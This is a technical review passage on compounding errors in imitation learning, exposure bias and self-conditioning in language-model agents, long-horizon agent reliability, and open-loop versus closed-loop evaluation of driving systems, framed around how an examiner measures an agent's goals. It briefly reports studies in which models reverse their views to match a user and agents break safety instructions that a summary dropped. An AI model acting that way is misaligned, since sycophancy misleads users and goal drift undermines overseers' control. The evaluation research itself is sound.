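Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space, where the kart could fall off at any point. A person drove the demonstration laps, and a linear controller learned to steer from the screen image. Cloning didn't improve with more human laps, because they were nearly all alike and taught the controller little about recovering. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 states per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With an earlier iterative method by Ross and Bagnell, it still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

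In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a good distance, which left the clone with no examples of how to get free. The Mario trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner labelled those states and it learned to get out. Stages average 4,200 to 4,300 units in length, and DAgger's Mario travelled an average of about 2,980 units per stage, or 3,030 when the planner kept some control in the early rounds. An open-loop test on the planner's recordings would have missed the clone's main failure, however many recordings it used.

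The gain was smaller in a third task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where the program's previous guess was only a small part of its next input. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%.

### When no learner can avoid the quadratic rate

Ross and Bagnell's result left open whether a cleverer method could do better with the same demonstrations. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a cloned policy copies the expert perfectly after a single recorded run. The example shows how badly a policy with an error rate of ε can perform, but not that a learner must have that error rate.

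Rajaraman and colleagues therefore measured loss against the number of demonstrations, $N$. They assumed a finite set of $|S|$ states and a learner that doesn't know the environment's rules in advance. For any learning method, they proved, there is some environment and some expert for which the expected loss is at least of order

$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}.$$

This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can run in the environment for $N$ episodes and ask the expert what to do at each state it visits. Plain cloning achieves the same rate with a deterministic expert, so DAgger has no advantage in the worst case.

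The quadratic rate arises because the learner lacks information. At each step it has a chance of about $|S|/N$ of reaching a state where it has never seen the expert act, so it has to guess. In the environment built for the proof, the learner cannot recover from a wrong guess. The chance that it has guessed wrong by step $t$ is about $|S|t/N$, and summing this over $T$ steps gives the quadratic rate, up to a constant factor.

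This doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, because a permanent mistake makes $\mu$ about as large as $T$. When each mistake adds at most $\mu$ to the total loss, DAgger's loss falls to order $\mu|S|T/N$. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews this result. Knowing the environment's rules also helps, because the learner can then plan a recovery that the expert never demonstrated. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues showed in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) that with a deterministic expert and known rules, the loss can be held to order $|S|T^{3/2}/N$. They also proved that no method can improve on the power 3/2 in general when there are at least three states.

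### Logarithmic loss and shared parameters

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that cloning can do much better than its reputation if one policy, with one set of parameters, acts at every step. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result. The learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's own, and a run's total reward lies between 0 and $R$. The learner picks the policy with the smallest logarithmic loss, which is the sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over every recorded state and action. If the expert is deterministic, then with high probability the loss relative to the expert is at most of order

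$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

The length of the run doesn't appear here. Adding up the logarithms over a run gives the log-probability of all the expert's actions in that run, so the learner chooses the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable. By standard results on such estimates, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run is at most about $\log|\Pi|/N$, and a departure can lose at most $R$. With $\log|\Pi|$ = 10 and 1,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, at most about 1% of runs depart from the expert, whether they last 100 steps or 1,000.

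If the agent can earn up to 1 at each step, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly. This is compatible with the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound because a policy shared across steps gets more examples from longer demonstrations, so ε can shrink roughly as $1/T$. It is also compatible with Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound, where the expert can use a separate rule for each step. With two actions, there are $2^{|S|T}$ such policies. The logarithm of this number is proportional to $|S|T$, and substituting it into the formula gives $|S|T^2/N$ again.

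A stochastic expert, which sometimes takes different actions in the same state, is harder to copy. The guarantee becomes $R\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$. With $R = T$, keeping the loss fixed as runs get longer takes a number of demonstrations that grows with $T^2$, compared with $T$ for a deterministic expert. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a lower bound of order $T/\sqrt{N}$ for methods that fit each step without data from later ones, and notes that it matches the one in the 2024 work. A tighter proof therefore could not remove the quadratic growth in demonstrations for these methods.

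The expert's own mistakes can greatly increase the amount of data a learner needs. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert whose action at each step comes from a noise distribution with probability η, and a learner that tries to match what the expert would achieve without the noise. With 5% noise, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations are free of it. Once η exceeds roughly $1/T$, the number of demonstrations needed by a learner that has nothing else grows exponentially with $T$. If the learner can query the noisy expert in the states it visits itself, a number of rounds that grows with $T^2$ is enough. Both results assume that the learner knows how the noise works. Labels on the agent's own states are therefore essential for avoiding exponential growth here, although they bring no benefit in the 2024 setting without further assumptions.

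### Continuous actions

The results so far count any difference between the agent's action and the expert's as a disagreement. That makes sense for button presses, but a network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the expert's number exactly, so ε is 1 and $T^2\varepsilon$ is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, make this precise with a class of functions that a learner can approximate to within $1/n$ from $n$ examples, even though its output is still expected to be inexact everywhere. The natural measure is then the distance between the two actions, but errors measured this way can compound exponentially.

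Their main theorem shows that a learner's errors can grow exponentially with the length of a run, even in a stable system. The expert and the environment are both smooth and deterministic, and the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The learner has recordings of the expert but can't try anything out and doesn't know the environment's rules. Its policy must be smooth and without memory, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state. For every such learner, there is a problem in the family on which the loss over its own runs of $T$ steps is at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times an error that an ordinary learner could achieve on the expert's states. At $T$ = 100, $1.05^T$ is about 130. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

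A one-dimensional example from the same paper, with numbers added, shows how this happens. The agent has to keep a quantity $x$ near zero, and each step changes it to either $1.1x + u$ or $-1.1x + u$, where $u$ is the agent's action. The agent can't tell from the expert's recordings which rule applies. If an error has moved $x$ to 0.001, setting $u = -1.1x$ removes the error immediately under the first rule but makes it 2.2 times as large at every step under the second. With $u = 1.1x$, the outcomes are swapped. If the agent does nothing, the error grows by 10% a step under either rule, reaching about 14 after 100 steps. Any smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero, so it must fail under at least one of the rules.

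This example is unstable when left alone, whereas the two possible systems in the main theorem would be safe if the policy did nothing. But doing nothing would not match the expert's recorded actions, and every smooth policy that matches them amplifies small errors in one of the two systems.

Policies with memory, abrupt changes of action or randomness that varies with the state can avoid the error growth in this construction. If the environment is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, errors can grow as $2^T$ up to a fixed ceiling under any kind of policy. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth when the expert keeps the system stable and its recorded states are spread widely enough, provided both policies are smooth and the cloning error is already small. Demonstrations that include some random disturbance can meet the condition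 on spread.

In one of their experiments, the error on held-out expert data fell throughout training while the agent's own runs got worse. Picking the version with the lowest held-out error would have meant picking one of the worst to run. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, finds a related problem in robots whose low-level controllers turn a policy's target positions into movement. The bound on failures depends on the held-out error multiplied by how strongly the controller amplifies errors, so ranking controller settings by held-out error alone can put them in the wrong order.

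### Does compounding explain why robots act without looking?

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several before taking a new observation. Roboticists call this open-loop execution, which is unrelated to scoring actions on recorded states. Open-loop execution often improves success, and the usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound.

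*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) provides theoretical support for this explanation. In its setting, errors can grow as $2^T$ over $T$ steps for a policy without memory. Executing $k$ actions at a time limits the growth to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$, if the policy fits the demonstrator well over the whole sequence. For 20 steps and $k$ = 5, that is roughly 1,300 instead of a million. But a policy that chooses every action separately, from an observation several steps old, gets exactly the same reduction, so making fewer decisions can't be essential to it.

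Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested whether long open-loop execution helps mainly because it limits compounding. If so, reducing compounding by other means should make it unnecessary, and the best number of actions to execute at a time should fall towards one. In their task, a simulated robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. The policies saw only the two latest frames and executed between 1 and 15 actions at a time. One scripted expert acted only on what those two frames could show. Another, much like a person, also followed hidden plans, paused for varying lengths of time and made repeated attempts at alignment.

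To reduce compounding, Zeng and colleagues used HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger for human experts. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed it in *HG-DAgger* because labelling actions without being fully in control is awkward for people and probably lowers the quality of the labels. Zeng and colleagues started with policies trained on 200 demonstrations. They found the runs that failed, marked by hand the moment when an expert should have stepped in, reset the simulator to that moment and recorded the expert's correction. They did this for three rounds, adding 40 corrections each time.

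For policies trained on the expert with hidden plans, the best number of actions to execute at a time did not noticeably change. For those trained on the simpler expert, the results shifted slightly towards executing fewer actions at a time. Changing the expert mattered much more. Policies trained on the simpler expert did best executing one action at a time in all four simulated tasks, while policies trained on human demonstrations did best with an intermediate number. Compounding had a clear effect only when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the simpler expert did best with four actions at a time.

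In this setting, compounding explains only a small part of the benefit. The main reason seems to be that a policy with two frames of memory has no record of how long it has paused or how often it has tried to align the leg. It may repeat a reasonable movement until time runs out, and committing to several actions gets it past that point. Results from policies with longer memory support this account. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden plans, policies given 12 to 20 frames and executing fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

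The HG-DAgger test covered only one simulated task. For the policies trained on the expert with hidden plans, the corrections also depended on hidden plans, so they may have reinforced the confusion. The result is still a reason for examiners to diagnose failures carefully. A robot that aligns a table leg forever and one that has drifted off course both fail to reach the next stage, but more training on its own mistakes may not help the first robot.

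### What agreement with a reference guarantees

The first theorem applies to more than lost reward, because its derivation does not require the cost to measure success. The agent's run and the reference's run are the same until the first disagreement, and the chance of any disagreement in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. The frequency of any event, such as entering the room with the coin, can therefore differ between the two by at most $T\varepsilon$. With $T$ = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the rate at which the agent enters the room is within one percentage point of the reference's. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 1, so the agent could enter the room on every run or on none.

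This requires discrete actions, a deterministic reference, the same environment and starting states, and an error rate ε measured on new reference runs. It also requires ε to be far below $1/T$, which is very hard to achieve on long tasks. At 1,000 steps, an agent that agrees with the reference 99.9% of the time does not meet this condition, because its error rate equals $1/T$.

Even a very small ε is weak evidence about a choice in a state that the reference rarely visits. Suppose a human player enters the room in 1% of 100-step runs, spends one step there deciding, and always goes for the coin. An agent that always turns towards the exit in the room but copies the player everywhere else disagrees on one recorded state in 10,000. It scores 99.99%, and the theorem correctly implies that its behaviour differs in at most 1% of runs. The examiner cares about exactly those runs, so agreement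 in the conflict state needs to be measured separately.

If the reference can also judge states that the agent reaches, the examiner can measure disagreement there and use the bound with μ. To do this, the examiner needs to know how much a single mistake worsens the outcome. One way to find out is to hand control to the reference at various points in the agent's runs and measure how much the reference recovers. This still doesn't tell the examiner anything about a room the agent never enters.

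These theorems do not show which goal an agent has. On the training levels, the coin-seeking and exit-seeking agents can both have ε = 0 and no loss. When an examiner moves the coin, the starting states change, and the old ε no longer limits what either agent will do. A large loss does not show that an agent has a different goal either. The cloned Mario, for example, stood against a wall because it had not learned how to get past it.

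The effect of distance and recovery on the reach rate does carry over. Suppose a conflict lies 300 steps along a route. An agent that leaves the route with probability 1% at each step and never finds its way back will reach the conflict in about 5% of runs. An agent that slips just as often but recovers quickly will nearly always reach it, given enough time. The two agents would have different reach rates even if they had the same goal, so an examiner who compares agents needs to know how well each one recovers.

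The two systems in Simchowitz and colleagues' proof also resemble two goals that agree throughout training. The expert's recordings look the same in both systems, but the agent needs different corrections in each once it leaves the expert's path. More recordings from the same path would not distinguish the systems, but recordings from a wider range of states could.

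## Exposure bias and self-made context in language models

A language model is first trained much like a cloned driving policy. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in human-written text from the correct tokens before it. When it generates text, many of the tokens before each prediction are its own. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. If the model writes a wrong date in its second sentence, its third must continue a passage containing that date, and training may have included few such passages. An agent built on a language model has the same problem on a larger scale, because its context holds its earlier commands, their results and its own mistaken remarks about them.

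*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) treats each token as an action and shows that ordinary language-model training is a form of behaviour cloning, so the quadratic bound on compounding errors applies. But researchers disagreed for several years about how much harm exposure bias does in practice.

### The early dispute

If exposure bias does much harm, a model should write noticeably better after real text than after its own. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* with a small model trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it a 20-token prompt and then a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens, either real or written by the model, and scored the 20 tokens it wrote next. Automatic scores for quality and diversity were at most about 1% better after real prefixes, and the gap didn't grow with prefix length.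 Human raters scored quality at 3.61 out of 5 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 of the model's own.

He and colleagues also shuffled the words in the real prefixes. This did more harm, since scores were 6% to 10% better after intact prefixes, but the harm faded as the model kept writing. They called this *self-recovery* and suggested that it keeps errors from building up.

Arora and colleagues instead added up the errors over a whole passage. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and let it continue to a length of up to 512. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for a perfect writer. At each token they compared the two models' probabilities, using the logarithm of their ratio, and summed the differences to get a total error $R(l)$ over $l$ tokens. If ε is the average error per token on real text, a model whose errors did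 not accumulate would have a total of $l\varepsilon$, so the excess is

$$\frac{R(l) - l\varepsilon}{l\varepsilon}.$$

The excess was 61% when GPT-2 always chose its most probable token, 39% when it sampled from its probabilities, and 25% when it sampled more randomly. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total error grew almost quadratically. Still, the total was less than twice what it would have been without accumulation, while the quadratic bound would allow it to be hundreds of times as large.

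Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts real text, did not capture this. Its correlation was 0.9997 with the average error on real text but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. Perplexity is an open-loop score, so it provides little information about what happens as the model continues from its own text.

The two sets of results can be at least partly reconciled. An excess that grows with length would be small in He and colleagues' prefixes, which never went much beyond 100 tokens. They also mostly used sampling, whereas Arora and colleagues found the largest excess with methods that favour the most probable text and often repeated the same sentence. The measures also treat unlikely tokens differently. When GPT-2 gives almost no probability to a token that is plausible under the reference model, that token can add a great deal to Arora and colleagues'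 sum of logarithms but has a limited effect on He and colleagues' scores. Both measures have flaws. He and colleagues admit that a model that ignored its context would pass their test, and the reference model that Arora and colleagues use in place of a perfect writer may assign poor probabilities in GPT-2's stranger passages. *DistillLens* (2026) applies a version of Arora and colleagues' measure to small models that learn from larger ones.

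### Three models of success over many steps

For agents, the practical question is how often they get through a task of $n$ steps. The simplest model gives every step the same success probability $p$, independent of the others, and no way to repair a mistake. An agent then completes the task with probability $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to get the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

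$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps when $p$ = 0.99 and at 693 steps when $p$ = 0.999. Raising $p$ by less than one percentage point therefore allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

In a second model, the error rate rises during the run. If it climbs evenly from 1% at the first step to 2% at the hundredth, an agent completes all 100 steps without an error 22% of the time, compared with 37% at a constant 1%.

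A third model allows recovery. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and an agent that is off track gets back with probability $r$. The chance that it is on track after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $e$ = 0.01 and $r$ = 0, this is again $0.99^n$, or 37% at 100 steps. With $r$ = 0.1, it levels off at about 91% as the task gets longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar model with three states, in which long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors.

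Success rates alone often can't show which model is right. Suppose each mistake makes further mistakes more likely, but a single mistake already fails the task. The chance of success then depends only on the error rate before the first mistake, so the success rate can follow $p^n$ exactly even if the agent becomes much more error-prone afterward.

Differences between tasks can also make an agent seem to improve during a task when it doesn't. Suppose its error rate is always 10% per step on half the tasks and 1% on the other half. The average starts at 5.5%, but among runs that have survived 20 steps it is only about 2.2%, because most of those runs are on the easier tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects the usual curves of success against task length. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents have a constant failure rate per minute of human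 work, and concluded in 2026 that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curves behind the second conclusion fit constant and even rising failure rates within tasks just as well.

The value of $p$ at a given step can also depend on the rest of the task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked the models for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version every time, and the longer lists in its prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. Some steps are also much harder than others. In a checkers puzzle that *LEAD* (2026) describes, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few. Such an agent could have a high average $p$ and still stop at the same place on most runs, before reaching the conflict an examiner had planned.

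### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge to study how errors affect later errors. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its value to a running total and reply with only the new total. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

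All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that, which hardly fits its near-perfect first turn. The models were also nearly perfect when they only looked up words or only added two numbers, so the difficulty seems to come from maintaining a total.

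To see whether individual turns were getting worse, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the run went on. The growing length of the conversation or the errors in it could explain the drop. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with their own and controlled what share were wrong. They then compared accuracy at turn 100, where all the histories were equally long.

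Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Larger models lost less accuracy with length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

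Thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The training may have weakened their tendency to produce a likely continuation of the preceding text, because it rewarded right answers. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the history after each turn, which may have helped. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

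Attempts to get the same benefit without thinking models had mixed results. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step were still affected by past errors. Telling Gemma3 to recheck the total helped at first but used up its context sooner. Showing a model only its most recent turns did help, but this task requires only the last total. An agent that must remember which doors it has tried needs more of its history.

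Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' records of failed agent runs. They judged that it resembled about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping task, and 48% in a simulated household. They made these judgements by hand from notes on what went wrong, so the figures don't establish that self-conditioning caused the failures.

### Old errors and new ones

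Keeping a running total requires several abilities, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored three of them separately. A model processed 400 records, one per message. For each record, it first had to write how many it had seen so far. It then had to mark the record as a duplicate if its code had appeared before, and otherwise copy the code in capitals and add two numbers. The main tests used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, in 20 runs on each of two machines.

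The count never went wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine, and copying and adding stayed fairly steady. But the error rate for duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it on the first machine, and rose similarly on the second. Late in a run, the model was no more likely than before to miss a code from 5 or 40 steps back. The additional errors came from codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only turn up late in a run, and from false alarms, which rose from 1 to 39. So an agent may seem to get worse with time partly because the questions get harder. Self-conditioning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, though this check rests on five late errors per machine.

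When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count failed in all 20 runs on both machines, while the effect on copying and adding was far smaller. In another test, Serval changed one of the model's past counts to make it 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. By Sinha and colleagues' scoring, those later steps would be correct, because the model added 1 each time. An examiner who reads a transcript should distinguish inherited errors from new ones, since an agent can reason correctly from a false record.

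When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In runs where irrelevant text kept disrupting the count, it restored the right number for at least five steps in 8 of 15 cases, and the count later went wrong again in 4 of those 8.

### Recovery in longer and more realistic tasks

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested the $p^n$ model on web agents. They built 65 imitation websites and 369 tasks, each divided into basic actions such as filling in a form or setting a slider. A task succeeds only if every required action does. Ten open-weight agents averaged 62% success on tasks with one action, and their average success on tasks with $n$ actions stayed within 3.8 percentage points of $0.62^n$ at every length. The formula gives 38% for two actions, 24%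 for three and 15% for four.

This implies little net recovery from one action to the next. If agents had often gone back and repaired failed actions, success on longer tasks should have been clearly above the curve. The 62% already includes repairs within a single action, and repairs between actions may have occurred but been offset by something else. An average over agents of different skill should lie above the curve even without any repairs. For example, two agents that succeed at 42% and 82% of single actions average 62%, but on three actions they average 31%, above the curve's 24%. Something may therefore have lowered success on the longer tasks, such as harder actions or the after-effects of earlier mistakes. The agents were also small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, because testing closed frontier models would have cost too much.

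Other results depart from $p^n$ in both directions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs of ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of those. The study concludes that reliability generally falls faster than the formula predicts. Yet the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on the long ones, well above the 34% predicted by $0.763^4$. Averaging over unequal models explains some of that difference, but the figures hardly support the study's general conclusion. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error.

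Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for stronger agents in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs of agents built on models including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, with steps labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake.

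Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. Getting the next step right is also much easier than recovering. Even in computer use, about 42% of the steps after a wrong one were correct, but a correct step doesn't necessarily undo earlier damage, such as a deleted file.

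These comparisons are observational, so hard tasks could cause both the first error and the second. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs on another benchmark that partly address this problem. With the model and task held constant, a departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with a 22.7-point increase in the chance that the next call would also depart from it. But agents do repair some errors. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), between 39% and 44% of the successful runs on 36 tasks contained an error the agent had noticed and fixed.

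Experiments that insert errors give better evidence of cause. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Performance dropped by 38% on spatial-reasoning problems and 40% on coding problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro could think before it answered, so thinking may not protect a model in every setting. Unlike in the running sum, the model saw a wrong answer to the same question it had to answer and could repeat it. Newer models may do better, and training can help. In the same paper, small models whose reinforcement learning included invented errors did 43% to 60% better in conversations with mistakes than models with ordinary reinforcement learning.

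Models can also recover from an error in the middle of their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, and had the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without addressing it in 45%. In the other 28%, the error led to a wrong answer.

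### Meeting the conflict after a mistake

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy, and a model that adds badly after a run of wrong totals has not changed its goals. The experiment closest to a test of goals is another by Nam and colleagues. They asked models 50 times whether they agreed with each of 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their employees. They then put the opposite view into the conversation and asked again. Some models reversed their usual answer to match the user's view or what they had supposedly said before. The history changed which option these models chose, without any error in arithmetic or lookup.

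*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, likewise treats drift away from a goal as a separate problem from falling accuracy. One cause it describes is software that summarises an agent's history to save space and drops a safety instruction because the instruction has not yet been relevant to the task. An agent that then violates the instruction may no longer have it in its context.

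For a language-model agent in the two-door level, reaching the room after a clean run and reaching it after three failed attempts to open the door are therefore different states. Suppose the agent goes for the coin 90% of the time after a clean run and 50% of the time after errors. Its overall rate of choosing the coin is 82% if errors precede 20% of arrivals, but 58% if they precede 80%. A version of the agent that makes fewer errors on the way could therefore appear to have a much stronger preference for coins, even if its choice rate after each kind of history is unchanged.

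For each arrival, an examiner should therefore record the number of earlier errors, how recent they were, whether the agent noticed them, and how much of its earlier reasoning and instructions is still in its context. The examiner can then vary the history as Sinha and colleagues did, changing the share of errors while keeping the conflict and the length of the conversation fixed. It helps to include mistakes unrelated to the goal, such as a misread number, as well as earlier moves toward one of the options, which the agent might just repeat. Inserted histories have a weakness, since a model may recognise that it did not write them. But natural arrivals can't replace them, because whatever made a run difficult could have caused both the errors and the choice.

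## Recorded test cases compared with closed-loop tests

An examiner who has a recording of a run that reaches the conflict can show that moment to any agent, with the same history every time. This avoids relying on natural runs, which often miss the conflict or reach it with messy histories, and it takes far less time than letting each agent act for hours. But an agent's answers on recorded states may not match what it does in control. Researchers have compared the two for driving systems and for agents that operate computers, and an agent can score higher or lower on recorded cases than in closed-loop tests.

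### Scoring an agent on a log

The log for an open-loop test of a driving system usually holds camera images, the car's speed and the positions of other road users along a route that a person drove. At each chosen moment, the system proposes an action, often a path for the next few seconds. The examiner scores the proposal by its distance from the path the person drove, or by rules such as whether it stays on the road, then discards it and moves to a later recorded moment. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the proposal, moves the other road users and produces new images from the car's new position.

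Discarding the agent's proposal can raise or lower its score. The agent returns to the recorded route after every mistake, so no mistake loses it more than one step. The three agents in the earlier example, which slipped on 1% of steps and lost between 1 and 37 steps out of 100, would all score 99% in an open-loop test. But an agent that prefers another route can't finish it, and may lose marks at every step.

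### Driving through recorded traffic

In *DriveE2E*, the tested car moves freely among replayed vehicles, so the benchmark lies between recorded test cases and closed-loop tests. Its 800 scenes come from about 100 hours of footage recorded by cameras above 15 intersections in Beijing. *DriveE2E* gives two practical reasons for replaying the traffic. Simulating reactions for so many road users would make large tests impractical, and existing models of reactive drivers can behave erratically at crowded intersections. Replay keeps the other vehicles' movements realistic, at least while the tested car stays close to the path and timing of the car it replaced.

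Once the tested car departs from the recording, the replay can produce accidents that no real driver would cause. Suppose a recorded car follows 15 metres behind the tested car, and both travel at 10 metres per second. If the tested car slows to 5 metres per second, a real driver behind it would brake, but the replayed car holds its speed and hits it three seconds later. A replay can also miss accidents. If the tested car cuts in just ahead of another vehicle, that vehicle holds its recorded course, when a real driver might have swerved into someone else.

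Replayed traffic can't be used for some tests of goals. For example, an examiner might want to know whether a system would force its way through a junction by relying on others to brake. In replayed traffic nobody brakes for the system, so the tactic never works, and the examiner can't observe how the system behaves once the tactic succeeds.

### Separating the causes of disagreement

Guan and colleagues give four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores differ. First, the agent's own actions take it to states the expert never visited. Second, open-loop measures often mark valid alternatives to the expert's actions as wrong. Third, a log doesn't include how other road users would react to the agent or what would happen if it broke a rule. Fourth, a closed-loop score depends on things other than the agent's choices, including the simulator's physics, random events, and the controller that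 turns a planned path into steering and braking.

An examiner can partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Running the same system in the same simulator with replayed traffic and with reactive traffic shows how much the reactions matter. Repeating a run with different random seeds shows how much of the result is chance. People can also judge how many of the proposals that the open-loop test marked wrong were acceptable. The remaining differences are harder to explain. A system may fail in a simulator simply because the rendered images look unlike the real ones it learned from, so a closed-loop score can't be treated as the ground truth for checking an open-loop score. Guan and colleagues recommend using at least one test on real recordings and one with reactive traffic.

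### Eight driving systems on two benchmarks

The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the proposed path and the one the person drove. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this distance with closed-loop scores for seven driving systems and found a rank correlation of −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance is better, but with only seven systems one of this size could easily be chance. The paper also cites an earlier study in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset, although it received only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road. A recorded speed reveals much about what the driver is about to do, whereas in a closed-loop test the speed results from the system's own earlier actions.

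Newer open-loop tests judge the proposed path by rules. In NAVSIM, a system sees a recorded scene and commits to a path for four seconds, while the other road users follow their recorded movements. Its score is

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12},$$

where NC measures the avoidance of at-fault collisions, DAC staying on the drivable area, TTC the safety margin before a possible collision, C comfort and EP progress along the route. If NC or DAC is zero, so is the whole score.

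Wang and colleagues compared this score with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes with reactive traffic in the simulator CARLA. A Bench2Drive score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A system that finishes the route but hits one vehicle (a factor of 0.6) and runs one red light (0.7) gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42 out of 100.

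They collected published results for 15 systems and found complete pairs of scores for eight. Three of the eight held the same rank on both benchmarks, four moved by one place and one moved by two, so the squared differences in rank add up to 8. The rank correlation is then

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 8}{8\times 63}\approx 0.90.$$

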